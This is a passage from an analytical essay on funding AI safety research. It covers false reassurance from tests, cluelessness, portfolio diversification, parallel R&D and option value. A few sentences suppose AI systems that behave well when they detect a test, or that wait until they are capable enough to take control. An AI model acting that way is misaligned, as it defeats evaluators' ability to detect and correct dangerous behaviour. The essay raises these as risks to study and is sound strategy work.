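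John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, partly shares Dai's conclusion, but for a different reason. He thinks the methods people use to make progress on visible problems often make less visible ones worse, and his main example is RLHF. (This could happen if raters penalise the faults they notice, so that the faults they miss survive training.) Wentworth is suspicious of any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly. Dai replied that the case against capabilities research has the same form, since a more capable system does harm only if somebody releases it too early or fails to secure it. Dai seems right. Other people's responses are among the consequences of an action, so the argument should be judged by how likely those responses are.

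Paul Christiano has defended work on RLHF. As Dai summarises his argument, solving visible problems can be a prerequisite for solving less visible ones. Researchers may have to learn to align current models before they can align much more capable ones. Dai responds by asking whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. That doesn't refute Christiano's point. If Christiano is right, some visible problems are worth solving even if leaders behave as Dai expects.

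The best evidence would be companies' records of their release decisions. Dai's mechanism is at work if a safety problem was the last thing delaying a release and the company released the model soon after somebody solved it. If the company was also waiting for computing capacity, or released the model with the problem unsolved, solving it did not affect the release date.

### False reassurance

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a test catches 60% of dangerous models and passes all the safe ones. A model that passes still has about a 9% chance of being dangerous. Whether the test helps depends on what the developer would have done without it. If the developer would have released the model anyway but will hold it back if it fails, the test cuts the chance of releasing a dangerous model from 20% to 8%. A developer that accepts risks of up to 10% would have held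 the model back without the test but will release it after a pass, so the test raises that chance from zero to 8%.

The harm in this example arises even though everyone understands the test, because the developer accepts more risk than is good for everyone else, who would suffer most of the damage. Overconfidence in the test makes the harm worse. A developer that thinks the test catches 90% of dangerous models will estimate the remaining risk at about 2% and go ahead even if its limit is 5%.

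The value of partial success also depends on how AI systems fail. If failures come in degrees, a slightly safer system does slightly less damage, so even weak results are useful. But a system might behave well until it is capable enough to take control and then fail completely. In that case, partial fixes could remove the early warnings and keep the product profitable while doing little to prevent the catastrophe.

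Line C is the most likely to give false reassurance. It has no value in the third state considered earlier, where advanced systems recognise tests, and it would do net harm there if people believed its results. C still has the smallest worst-case regret if that harm is below 4 points, but it has the largest if the harm is above 4.

Evaluators can reply that a test also gives people grounds to stop a release. They could partly measure whether reassurance outweighs alarm by planting known faults in models, counting how many the test finds, and comparing the result with developers' stated confidence. They would also need to know which models developers released only because of a passing result.

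### Drawing people away from better work

Dai says his argument began when he heard that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, and felt bad without knowing why. Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field, but he decided that he really wanted them to work on less visible problems. A commenter suggested that someone could join Anthropic and make those problems visible to its staff, and Dai hopes Carlsmith will do so.

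Whether research does this kind of harm depends on what it is compared with. If the probability that alignment is tractable is 60%, line A is worth 6.0 points compared with doing nothing, but the gain is only 1.8 points if its researchers would otherwise have worked on line B (new methods). At 40%, line A is still worth 4.0 points compared with doing nothing, but moving researchers to it from line B loses 1.8 points.

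Dai's own advice could also do this kind of harm. The commenter who doubts that leaders will stop says the most visible problems may also be the most important. If so, following Dai's advice would take scarce researchers away from urgent work. The same commenter suspects that many of the neglected problems are neglected for good reason.

A funder with more good applicants than places could better estimate how much its programme takes from other safety work by tracking what the people it narrowly rejected do next. If most of them leave the field or go into capabilities research, the programme probably takes little. If they go to other safety groups, the programme's contribution is the difference in value between the work its participants do and the work they would have done at those groups.

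### Cluelessness

The harms discussed so far are ones somebody has thought of. Philosophers have also worried, more generally, that an action's full consequences may be so obscure that nobody can call it good even in expectation.

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about an action's long-run effects. Greaves calls the first simple cluelessness. For example, helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive and so alters the rest of history. These effects will almost certainly matter more than the help itself. But we have no more reason to expect good effects from helping than from walking past, so they cancel out in expected value. Greaves therefore thinks simple cluelessness is not a problem for deciding what to do.

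Complex cluelessness arises when there are real arguments on both sides, they differ in kind, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Greaves's example is paying for bednets to protect children from malaria. Saving children affects the size of the population, and outside funding may weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. People disagree about how large these effects are and whether they are good or bad. Safety research looks much more like this than like helping someone across the road, since we have specific reasons to think it speeds up AI and specific reasons to think it makes AI safer. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

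Joyce holds that someone in this position should have a range of probabilities, and Greaves explores how they should then choose. The earlier funder's range for tractable alignment was 40% to 70%, and B is best at the bottom of that range, C in the middle and A at the top. On the most permissive rule Greaves considers, a funder may choose any option that no single alternative beats across the whole range, so all three are allowed. On the strictest, an option is ruled out if any alternative beats it anywhere in the range, so none is allowed. On a third, there is no fact of the matter about whether each option is allowed. Greaves thinks this third rule best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable. Arbitrariness alone would not explain it, since someone choosing between two equally good options also has to choose arbitrarily but has no reason to be troubled.

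*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) applies the permissive rule, which it calls maximality, to a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation saves a young child's life for about $4,500. Yet a donor who follows maximality, and cares only about doing the most good impartially, need not prefer either charity. Their indirect effects are so large and so obscure that some reasonable probabilities favour the malaria charity and others favour Make-A-Wish.

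Mogensen acknowledges that maximality can permit an option that is not the best at any of the probabilities. For example, it would permit a line worth 5.3 points in both states, because although A, B or C does better at every probability between 40% and 70%, no single one of them does better across the whole range. If results are proportional to spending, a funder could get more than 5.3 points at every probability in the range by giving a quarter of the budget to B and the rest to C.

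Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also titled *Cluelessness*, bases a stronger conclusion on unawareness, meaning that many possible consequences haven't occurred to us in any detail. He argues that we can prefer one action to another on impartial grounds only if we in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give the first a higher expected value. If our picture of the consequences is too coarse, we can't say what that idealised self would conclude. DiGiovanni thinks our picture is always too coarse when the consequences include everything that happens across the cosmos. If he is right, impartial concern for everyone gives no reason to prefer any action to any other, though other values, such as honesty and compassion, could still guide us.

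### Must one act anyway?

Several commenters on DiGiovanni's summary make or discuss the argument that cluelessness makes no practical difference. If it is false, people should do what they were going to do, and if it is true, no other action is better supported, so they lose nothing by doing the same. But someone who is clueless about total consequences still has other values, which may favour a different action. A researcher choosing between two equally honest and pleasant projects can accept the argument. It is less convincing for someone who would have to mislead colleagues or neglect their family for a very uncertain benefit to the distant future.

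Other critics hold that best guesses still rank the options, because people judge consequences at least slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has direct evidence of this for total consequences. Success at near-term forecasting is slight evidence for this claim, but the possibilities we think of may be a biased sample, and it is unclear how to weigh these two considerations. He also rejects the suggestion that unknown good and bad effects cancel out. Discovering a new consequence should change our view of those we haven't discovered, and there is no reason for the adjustments to balance exactly.

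Greaves herself raises a doubt, noting that choosing a degree course or deciding whether to have children also involves conflicting arguments with no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people manage without paralysis. DiGiovanni replies that we understand the mechanisms behind everyday problems much better, so arbitrary assumptions rarely reverse the answer. This is a difference of degree, and it is hard to say exactly how much understanding is enough.

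The debate is still open. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, describe an essay competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument that attracted 76 entries. Elliott Thornley won first prize for an essay that challenges the argument using third options and mixtures of options. The judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because, according to *Results*, the essays had not significantly changed their minds. (Two of the three had, of course, written the case for cluelessness.)

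The argument matters less to a research funder than its conclusion suggests. It applies equally to doing nothing, so it is no reason to stop safety research. It is also strongest against people who want to count every consequence for all time. A funder who only wants to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next few decades needs to know whether the work does that, not how the distant future will go. The mechanisms above make this difficult to judge, but researchers can at least collect evidence about them.

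### Which lines are most likely to help?

The answer depends largely on whether developers release systems by default or wait until the systems look safe. If they release by default, better training methods are likely to help as long as the spillover is small, and a test can only make developers more cautious. If they wait, better training methods and tests could both bring a dangerous release forward. Companies release models with known problems, which suggests that default release is more common today, but that could change if the recent support for a slowdown turns into policy.

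Finding and explaining problems that leaders have overlooked is probably the kind of safety research most likely to do more good than harm. It adds little to what models can do and gives nobody a reason to release one sooner. The main risks are that leaders ignore it, or that the problem turns out not to matter and good researchers have wasted their time.

Evaluation comes next, particularly if the evaluators measure how many faults their tests miss and the developer commits in advance to holding back a model that fails. Without those conditions, whether evaluation does more good than harm depends heavily on what the developer would have done if the model had not been tested.

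New methods cause little spillover while they are purely theoretical. If they succeed, they will make very capable systems easier to control and therefore more profitable, so any harm would tend to arrive along with the benefit. Improving current training methods has the weakest case of the three lines of research in the running example, because it improves the product most and companies are most likely to do it anyway. It may still do more good than harm, but a funder who chooses it should have a reason to think the work would not otherwise happen in time, and some idea of what the developer will do once it succeeds.

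## When does spreading effort beat concentrating it?

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify spreading money across research lines, though that is the usual advice. In the running example, line A (improving current training methods) has an expected value of 6.0 points, compared with 5.8 for C (evaluation and monitoring) and 4.2 for B (new methods). If returns are constant, half the budget achieves half as much. Each tenth of the budget moved from A to C then lowers the expected value by 0.02 points, and each tenth moved to B lowers it by 0.18, so a funder who trusts the estimates should put everything into A.

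### Diminishing returns

The case for spreading usually rests on diminishing returns. Researchers tend to do the most promising projects in a line first, so later money buys less. Suppose that results are proportional to the square root of effort, so that a quarter of the budget buys half of what the whole budget would, and that the contributions of the three lines add up. If a, b and c are the shares of the budget that go to each line, the expected value is:

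6.0√a + 4.2√b + 5.8√c

At the best split, the last dollar adds the same expected value in every line, because otherwise the funder could gain by moving it. With square-root returns, this happens when the shares are proportional to the squared expected values, which are 36, 17.6 and 33.6, so the funder should give about 41% to A, 20% to B and 39% to C. This split is worth 9.3 points, compared with 6.0 for A alone. Even if alignment turns out to be tractable, the split is worth more than A alone, at 11.2 points compared with 10.

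Even a funder with no uncertainty should spread its effort. If it knew that alignment was tractable, the best split would be about 67% for A, 33% for C and less than 1% for B, which would be worth 12.2 points compared with 10 for A alone. The reason to give B a substantial share is uncertainty about whether alignment is tractable.

How much the funder gains by spreading depends on how fast returns diminish. If doubling the effort multiplied results by nearly 1.9, instead of the square-root rule's 1.4, the best split would be about 57% for A, 41% for C and 2% for B, and would be worth only 6.3 points. Nobody has measured how fast returns diminish in safety research, so the 9.3 is only an illustration. The exact shares matter little. Under the square-root rule, equal thirds are worth 9.2 points, but leaving out C reduces the best possible result to 7.3.

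### Critical mass

Each additional unit of effort can also produce more than the last. A researcher working alone has nobody to find their mistakes, and some experiments are useless below a certain size. If results rose with the square of effort, spending the whole budget on A would still be worth 6.0 points, but splitting it into three equal shares would be worth only 1.8.

Returns more plausibly increase at first and diminish later. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) models a scientific community dividing its members between two methods of solving a problem. In one version, a method's chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly once enough people are working on it, and finally levels off. If the community has enough people to bring both methods to this final stage, it should do so. If it has too few to bring even one method there, everyone should use the better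 method. Between these cases, the better method should get slightly fewer people than it could usefully absorb.

A line that needs critical mass can still be worth funding. Suppose the square-root rule holds, except that B achieves nothing until it has half the budget. Leaving B out yields 8.3 points, but giving it half and dividing the rest between A and C yields 8.9. If B needs three-quarters of the budget, including it yields only 7.8 points, so the funder should drop it. In either case, giving B 10% to keep it going would be a waste.

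### Lines that fail together and lines that need each other

Whether lines of research tend to fail together matters when they are alternative ways of solving the same problem and one success is enough. Two lines that each have a 30% chance of success give a 51% chance of at least one success if they are independent, but only 30% if they always succeed or fail together. The chance is 60% if they can never both succeed because they depend on opposite assumptions. When the lines' contributions add up, a tendency to fail together doesn't change the expected value.

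Competition may lead researchers to choose projects that are too similar. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) consider two rival teams when society benefits only from the better result and the winner gets the whole reward. Similar projects have more closely correlated results, but unusual projects cost more. When a team chooses a less similar project, its rival is more likely to succeed if the team fails. This benefits society but not the team, so both teams choose projects that are too similar. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude tentatively that academics work on projects that are "far too similar". They also accept that increasing returns can outweigh the benefits of diversity, making a single project best.

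This result comes from a model, and safety research is not quite a winner-takes-all contest. But the result still gives funders a reason to pay extra for work that differs from other research. They also need to look for shared assumptions behind methods that seem different. Lines A and C, for example, use different techniques, but both are worth nothing if advanced systems behave well whenever they detect a test.

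Some lines of research are useless without each other. For example, a developer may be unable to use a new training method safely without a test that shows whether it works. If the combined value of the two lines is proportional to the product of the effort on each, the best split is half and half, even if researchers on one line become twice as productive. If the contributions added up instead, the more productive line should get a larger share.

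### Why a field should spread and a researcher should specialise

Kitcher illustrates the difference between what is best for a field and what seems best to its members with a story about chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. They all agree that crystallography gives an individual the better chance of success, so they all choose it, and the structure remains unsolved.

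In another version of Kitcher's model, returns diminish from the start. The number of people who should use the better method is then:

n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/(2k)

Here N is the size of the field, p₁ and p₂ are the chances of success that the better and worse methods would have with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly a method's chance of success rises as people join. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the methods can't both succeed. If p₁ is 50%, p₂ is 25% and k is 0.02, a field of up to about 35 people should use only the better method. A field of 100 should put 67 people on the better method and 33 on the other, which gives a 49% chance of success, compared with 43% if everyone used the better method. A field of 1,000 should divide almost equally, with 517 people on the better method and 483 on the other.

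Individual researchers should usually pick one line of research, and their choices together should spread the field across lines. One person in a field of 1,000 is too few to noticeably change the returns to any line, but the returns to that person's own effort increase for years as they learn the methods and the literature. Someone who splits each week equally among three lines may never become good at any of them.

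Which line of research someone should pick depends on their comparative advantage. Suppose a junior researcher can complete four projects a year on line A or one on line B, while a senior colleague can complete six on A or five on B. The senior researcher is more productive on both but should work on B if the field needs both lines. Together they would then complete four projects on A and five on B. If they swapped, they would complete six on A but only one on B, which would be better only if a project on A were worth more than twice as much as one on B.

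Theorists disagree about whether researchers would spread out sensibly on their own. Kitcher and the philosopher Michael Strevens argue that scientists who want credit for being first can end up well divided among methods, since a crowded method gives each newcomer less chance of credit. Dasgupta and Maskin's model suggests that this incentive is too weak. According to the research summary *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon found that slightly relaxing two assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models changes how the models behave. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argue in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* that Weisberg and Muldoon haven't shown that dividing scientists among approaches helps them gain knowledge, and that deliberately seeking new approaches is not always the best way to search.

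The theory is too unsettled for funders to assume that a field will correct its own imbalances. Established researchers are also hard to move between methods, so *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* concludes that training and recruitment deserve careful planning.

### What a small funder should do

The best split for a whole field is usually wrong for a funder who controls a small part of it. Suppose 70% of the field's existing effort goes to A, 5% to B and 25% to C, and the square-root formula describes the field. A new funder adds resources equal to 5% of the total. Copying the ideal split of 41%, 20% and 39% would reduce risk by about a further 0.27 points, while putting everything into B would reduce it by about 0.39 points.

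B remains the best choice until the funder has added about 8% to the field's total effort, at which point the next dollar would do as much good in C. The funder would have to increase the field's effort by about 70% before it made sense to give A any more money. A small funder can therefore put all its money into B and still make the field's portfolio more balanced.

This assumes that other funders don't react. If a large funder always brings B up to a fixed target, a small grant to B frees some of the large funder's money, and in effect pays for whatever the large funder does with it. Several small funders could also notice the same gap and all fill it at once. Both problems are easier to avoid if funders tell one another what they plan to support.

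If B needs a critical mass of effort, say 10% of the field's total, before it achieves anything, a funder who can raise B's share only from 5% to 6% will achieve nothing alone. That funder should find partners or support something else.

### Parallel development

In the 1950s, economists at RAND criticised the US Air Force for choosing weapon designs too early. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, argued for running competing projects during the early, cheap stages of development. Competing projects are most useful when the desired technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

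*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reconstructs a worked example from a 1961 article by Nelson. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 40% chance of proving good, in which case finishing it will take another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it will take another $100 million and 50 months.

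With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes at once, the chance that neither is good falls to 36%, the expected cost to $88 million, and the expected time to 50.8 months. Adding more prototypes saves more time but raises the expected cost. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes is the best number.

Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of the Air Force building one prototype and trying another only if the first was poor. With up to three attempts, this costs only $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. Building two prototypes at once is better only if a month's delay costs more than about $0.5 million. Trying designs in sequence becomes more attractive if each failure helps researchers choose the next design, and less attractive if parallel teams can learn from one another.

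In Scherer's simulations of many trials, each with a low chance of success, running the trials in two rounds is considerably more profitable than running them all at once, because a success in the first round makes the second unnecessary. Adding a third or fourth round makes little further difference.

This supports trying several safety research approaches cheaply, then putting most of the money into those that work. Funders with shorter timelines should run more of these trials at the same time. But a six-month safety project may not show whether a method will work on a much more capable system, whereas the Air Force could learn which designs were good from the prototypes in Nelson's example.

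### The Manhattan Project

The standard historical example of spreading effort is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In the spring of 1942, its leaders were considering five ways of producing the fissile uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, each of which would cost about $100 million. James Conant, one of those leaders, thought all five looked equally promising, but warned that unforeseen delays could make some of them six months or a year slower than others. In a letter quoted in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011), he wrote that discarding any of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

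The leaders' opinions about the best method were unreliable. Scherer notes that the ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, spinning uranium in centrifuges was one of the two favourites, but in November 1942 the project cancelled its centrifuge plant because the technique had proved too difficult.

Los Alamos also worked on more than one bomb design. Its main effort went into a gun that would fire one piece of fissile material into another. As a backup, a small group studied implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium. An even smaller group studied a fusion bomb, which nobody expected to be ready during the war.

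By the summer of 1944, the Manhattan Project was close to failure on both materials. None of the uranium processes was producing uranium enriched enough for the gun design. Plutonium from the new reactor was so unstable that it would start reacting before the gun could bring the two pieces together, so, as Lenfle points out, the project had no bomb design that could use it.

Parallel work helped save the Manhattan Project, partly because its leaders could combine methods as well as choose between them. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks. He also suggested using thermal diffusion, a uranium process that the project had discarded at the start. It could not enrich the uranium enough on its own, but it could enrich it slightly before another process took over. By the spring of 1945, the project was passing uranium through thermal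 diffusion, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation in turn, although its leaders had thought of the last two as rivals.

Lenfle concludes that managers of parallel projects can move people between approaches, combine approaches and add new ones, as well as choose a winner. The uranium processes were easy to combine because they all produced enriched uranium, and one plant could use another's output. Some lines of safety research may fit together in this way, for example if evaluators find faults that better training can remove, but others won't.

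The Manhattan Project is weak evidence for spreading effort in general. People cite it because it succeeded, and we don't know how it would have gone with fewer approaches. It also had almost unlimited money and the support of much of American science and industry. Lenfle thinks its managers would probably have done more basic research first with more time. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes Lenfle and a co-author, who report that experienced project managers react with distaste when they hear how the project really worked.

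A more basic difference from AI safety is that the physicists could tell whether they had succeeded. They could measure enrichment, and they tested the implosion bomb in July 1945. Kitcher's model also assumes that people can recognise a correct answer. If nobody can check teams' claims to have aligned a system, adding more teams increases the chance that one of them is right, but also the chance that a developer picks one that is wrong.

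### Portfolios in AI safety

*Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) is an early argument for spreading AI safety research across several approaches. Researchers disagreed about how similar future AI would be to current systems, whether people should specify goals directly or have systems learn them from data, and whether building AI from separate modules would be safer. Krakovna argued that a line of research is worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. By this standard, the theoretical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was useful, though controversial, because no other group was making the same combination of assumptions.

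This is a good way to find lines of research that might fail together. It helps less with deciding how much money each should get, because an assumption can be both neglected and very unlikely. The post's examples show how hard it is to list the possibilities in advance. Many of them concern reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn rewards, and the post doesn't discuss the large language models that later became the main subject of safety research.

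Other supporters of diversification have compared research to investment, arguing that if a field puts everything into its best option and that option fails, the whole field fails. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models, thinks this analogy is mistaken because investors accept a lower average return in exchange for less variation, while people trying to prevent a catastrophe should reduce its probability as much as possible. Nanda thinks the important questions are what each person is best at and whether an extra person in a field adds more or less than the last. Nanda suspects that returns increase at first, because research is hard to do alone, and doubts that it is obvious where they start to diminish in a field as small as AI safety. If alignment work reduces risk only once it is fully mature, it could even be right to concentrate all of it on the kind of AI most likely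 to become AGI.

Nanda is right about variance, because reducing the chance of catastrophe is not like insuring a house. But this does little to weaken the case for diversification if each line of research has diminishing returns or the lines are alternative solutions to the same problem. Nanda probably also favours a diverse portfolio overall, because of what people would learn from it.

### Should effort follow probability?

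*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, offers a more detailed way to think about a portfolio. It develops an idea from Chris Olah of Anthropic and classifies possible worlds by what would be enough to align transformative AI:

| Level | What would be enough |
|---:|---|
| 1 | Avoiding obviously bad goals in training |
| 2 | Careful training on human feedback |
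| 3 | Adding feedback from AI systems |
| 4 | AI help in supervising tasks that people can't check alone |
| 5 | AI help in researching better supervision |
| 6 | Supervision that also examines a model's internal workings |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems |
| 8 | Theory developed in advance, because experiments would be unsafe or too late |
| 9 | Replacing deep learning, the basis of current AI |
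| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

The order of the levels is tentative, and the steps between them are not equal. The post suggests that the jumps from level 5 to 6 and from level 7 to 8 are especially large.

Some alignment researchers have proposed dividing effort in proportion to how likely one thinks each level of difficulty is. Someone who thinks there is a 75% chance that alignment is hard, a 20% chance that it is easy and a 5% chance that it will solve itself would put 75% of the work into the hard case, then adjust for people's skills and for timelines.

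The ends of the scale show that this can't be right as a general rule. Alignment research has little to add at level 1 and can't succeed at level 10, however likely those levels are. (It may still be worth demonstrating that alignment is impossible, so that people stop building such systems. At level 1, the post recommends more work on misuse and other problems.)

Matching effort to probability is correct if each doubling of effort reduces risk by the same amount in every state where the work is relevant. If instead a doubling reduces risk by 4 points when alignment is easy but only 1 point when it is hard, the weights in the earlier example become 0.20 × 4 = 0.80 and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. The easy case should then get about 52% of the effort and the hard case 48%. Multiplying probability by tractability is therefore better than using probability alone, but it isn't a general rule either. Under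 the square-root rule, the funder has to square the products. In Kitcher's model, the best split between the same two methods is about 2 to 1 in a field of 100 people and nearly 1 to 1 in a field of 1,000.

A bigger problem is that the probabilities apply to states of the world, while funders choose among lines of research. In the running example, A is best if alignment is tractable and B is best if it is hard. Matching effort to the probabilities would give 60% to A, 40% to B and nothing to C, because C is best in neither state. With square-root returns, this split yields 7.3 points, 2 fewer than the best split. Nearly all of the loss comes from leaving out C rather than from how the money is divided between A and B.

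The levels create a similar problem because later techniques build on earlier ones. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that difficulty is at level 4 or 5 and a 30% chance that it is at level 6 or 7. Matching effort to probability would give 30% of the effort to the supervision methods of levels 4 and 5. But the methods of levels 6 and 7 also need good supervision, so this work would have a 60% chance of being useful.

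The best rule is to compare the expected value of the next unit of effort in each line of research. Tractability estimates for the hard states deserve particular caution because few people have worked on level 8 or 9, so slow progress there may reflect a lack of effort as well as difficulty.

Olah advises supporting any method beyond the "present margin of safety research", meaning one that would otherwise go unstudied and that reduces risk in some scenarios. This rightly accounts for what others are already doing, but many methods would qualify. *Ten Levels* warns that a technique too weak for the real level of difficulty could divert resources or hide dangerous behaviour. A funder who finds two neglected methods still has to estimate how likely each is to be needed, what another year of work on it would add, and how much harm it could do if it falls short.

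## Which research choices can be undone, and what is that worth?

A funder can usually divide its budget differently next year, but by then researchers will have specialised, new institutes will have hired staff, and other people will have read the published results. A funder that expects to learn more about the cruxes should therefore consider how easily it could leave a research line, as well as how much good the line does.

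### What it takes to undo a choice

How reversible a choice is depends on what it costs to undo, how completely undoing it restores the earlier situation, and how long that takes. A choice can do well on one of these and badly on another. A donor can close a new institute within a year, for instance, but can't give its staff back the time they spent there, and some of them will leave the field. These are rough judgements about typical cases:

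| Choice | Cost of undoing it | What stays changed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year grant | Low | The money already spent | Up to a year |
| Hire | Moderate, mostly for the employee | The employee's other plans, and some trust | Months |
| Specialised career | High, mostly for the researcher | Years of training that may not transfer | Years |
| New institute | High | Start-up money, and people who left other work | A year or more |
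| Published method | No payment would be enough | Everyone who read it still knows it | Never |
| Law | High, in political effort | Habits and investments that grew up around it | Often years |

Publishing a method is the clearest example of a research choice that can't be undone. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) treats all research and development as irreversible, on the grounds that people who have learnt to build bombs will always know how. A researcher who is unsure whether a method would mainly help safety or capabilities can hold it back now and publish it later, but can't take it back once it is published. The drawback of waiting is that other safety researchers can't build on the method in the meantime.

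Laws are hard to undo because legislatures rarely return to them. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, note that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They also describe SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill that covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built one of the best systems of the time on a model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The governor had vetoed the bill, but if it had become law, legislators would have needed another bill to correct the threshold. A regulator could have updated its own definition much faster.

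How easily a research choice can be reversed depends partly on how it is designed. A funder can leave a two-year grant more easily if the grant includes a review after the first year, and a researcher who has learnt several methods can change direction more easily than one who has learnt only one. The OECD mentions fishing fleets as a standard example of an investment with only one use. The expertise gained from a career studying the quirks of one type of model could also have only one use.

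### Option value

Option value is the gain from being able to choose again after learning more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea into environmental economics, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the simplest version. A decision-maker can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods, but development is permanent. If they preserve the land in the first period, they can choose again in the second, when they will know what each use is worth.

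Writing P and D for the second-period benefits of preserving and developing, and E for an average weighted by probability, the formula is:

option value = E[the larger of P and D] − the larger of E[P] and E[D]

The first term is the payoff the decision-maker can expect if they learn the benefits before choosing, and the second is the payoff they can expect if they must choose using only the averages. The difference can't be negative, because someone who has learnt the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion, so the earlier reason for rejecting the insurance argument doesn't count against option value. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have used only the averages and so left option value out.

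### The example in two halves

In the running example, suppose the funder spends the budget in two halves, each achieving half of what the whole budget would. Between the two, the funder learns for certain whether alignment is tractable. Line A (improving current training methods) is so specialised that a funder who leaves it loses 60% of the value of later effort, because staff have to retrain and the equipment doesn't suit the new work. Skills from line C (evaluation and monitoring) transfer fully, so a funder who leaves C loses nothing.

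If the funder starts with A, the first half is worth 3.0 points on average. If alignment proves tractable, the funder stays with A and gains another 5 points. If it proves hard, the funder moves to line B (new methods), where half the budget would normally be worth 4.5 points but is now worth only 1.8. If the funder starts with C, the first half is worth 2.9 points, and the second half is worth the full 5 if alignment proves tractable or the full 4.5 if it proves hard.

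- Start with A: 3.0 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1.8 = 6.72
- Start with C: 2.9 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 7.70

Starting with C gives up 0.1 points at first and gains 1.08 later. It is better than starting with A if leaving A uses up more than about 6% of later effort. The assumption that leaving C takes no effort is probably too generous, but C stays ahead unless leaving it uses up more than about 20%. Starting with A is better only if the probability that alignment is tractable is above about 76%, compared with 57% without learning.

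For the second half, the formula gives an option value of 1.8 points. A funder who knows the answer can expect 4.8 points, while one who doesn't can expect at most 3.0, by choosing A.

That figure leaves out what the funder gave up to stay flexible. Fisher treated his measure as equivalent to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's measure for business investments, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the two. Fisher's is the value of learning, given that the land is still intact. Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of keeping the land intact, given that one will learn. In the example, the net value is 1.7 points compared with an irrevocable commitment to A, after subtracting the 0.1 points lost by starting with C. The funder should base its decision on the net value.

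Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, adds that some of the standard results change if people can develop part of the land. Research funders can nearly always do the equivalent by putting some money into a specialised line and keeping the rest flexible.

### Counting the options that remain

Calculating option value requires probabilities, but the operational researcher Jonathan Rosenhead helped develop a measure of flexibility that does not. *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions* (Gupta and Rosenhead, 1968) is about companies that plan a series of investments over many years. The plan that looks best at the start may look poor halfway through, so Gupta and Rosenhead wanted companies to take particular care over the early investments, because most of the learning comes later.

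*Robustness Analysis* (Rosenhead, 2013) defines robustness as the share of acceptable final options that a first commitment leaves open. For example, a funder might list ten research programmes that it would be content to be running in 2031. A large grant for specialised training work that left four of them within reach would have a robustness of 40%, while a grant for evaluation that left eight would have a robustness of 80%.

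This measure is easy to calculate and makes people say where they would be happy to end up. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Robustness Analysis* notes that analysts can also apply it to several possible futures, which would show whether a first step keeps options open in the futures where the funder would want them. But doing nothing often scores 100%, because it rules nothing out until time runs short. The measure also ignores what the first step itself achieves. *Viewpoints*, a set of journal comments from 1973, describes it as a supplementary criterion, which seems right.

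Another difficulty is that each option is treated as either within reach or not. The funder who starts with A can still move to B, but would get only 40% of B's normal value. Whether B counts as acceptable then depends on where the funder sets its standard, which was already a weakness of robust satisficing.

### When flexibility is worth little

Saving the money until the crux is resolved is the most flexible choice, but money saved for later may buy less. Researchers can't store this year's working hours, some experiments need several years, and a dangerous system may arrive first. In the example, a funder who could wait and then spend the whole budget with no loss would expect 9.6 points, compared with 7.7 for starting with C. If the postponed half of the effort loses more than about 40% of its value, starting with C is better than waiting. If it loses all its value, waiting is worth only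 4.8 points, less than starting with either A or C.

Waiting is therefore also irreversible, and the lost time matters more as a deadline approaches. A funder who expects transformative AI in 2040 may lose little by spending a year on reflection, but one who expects it in 2027 may have no time left after that year.

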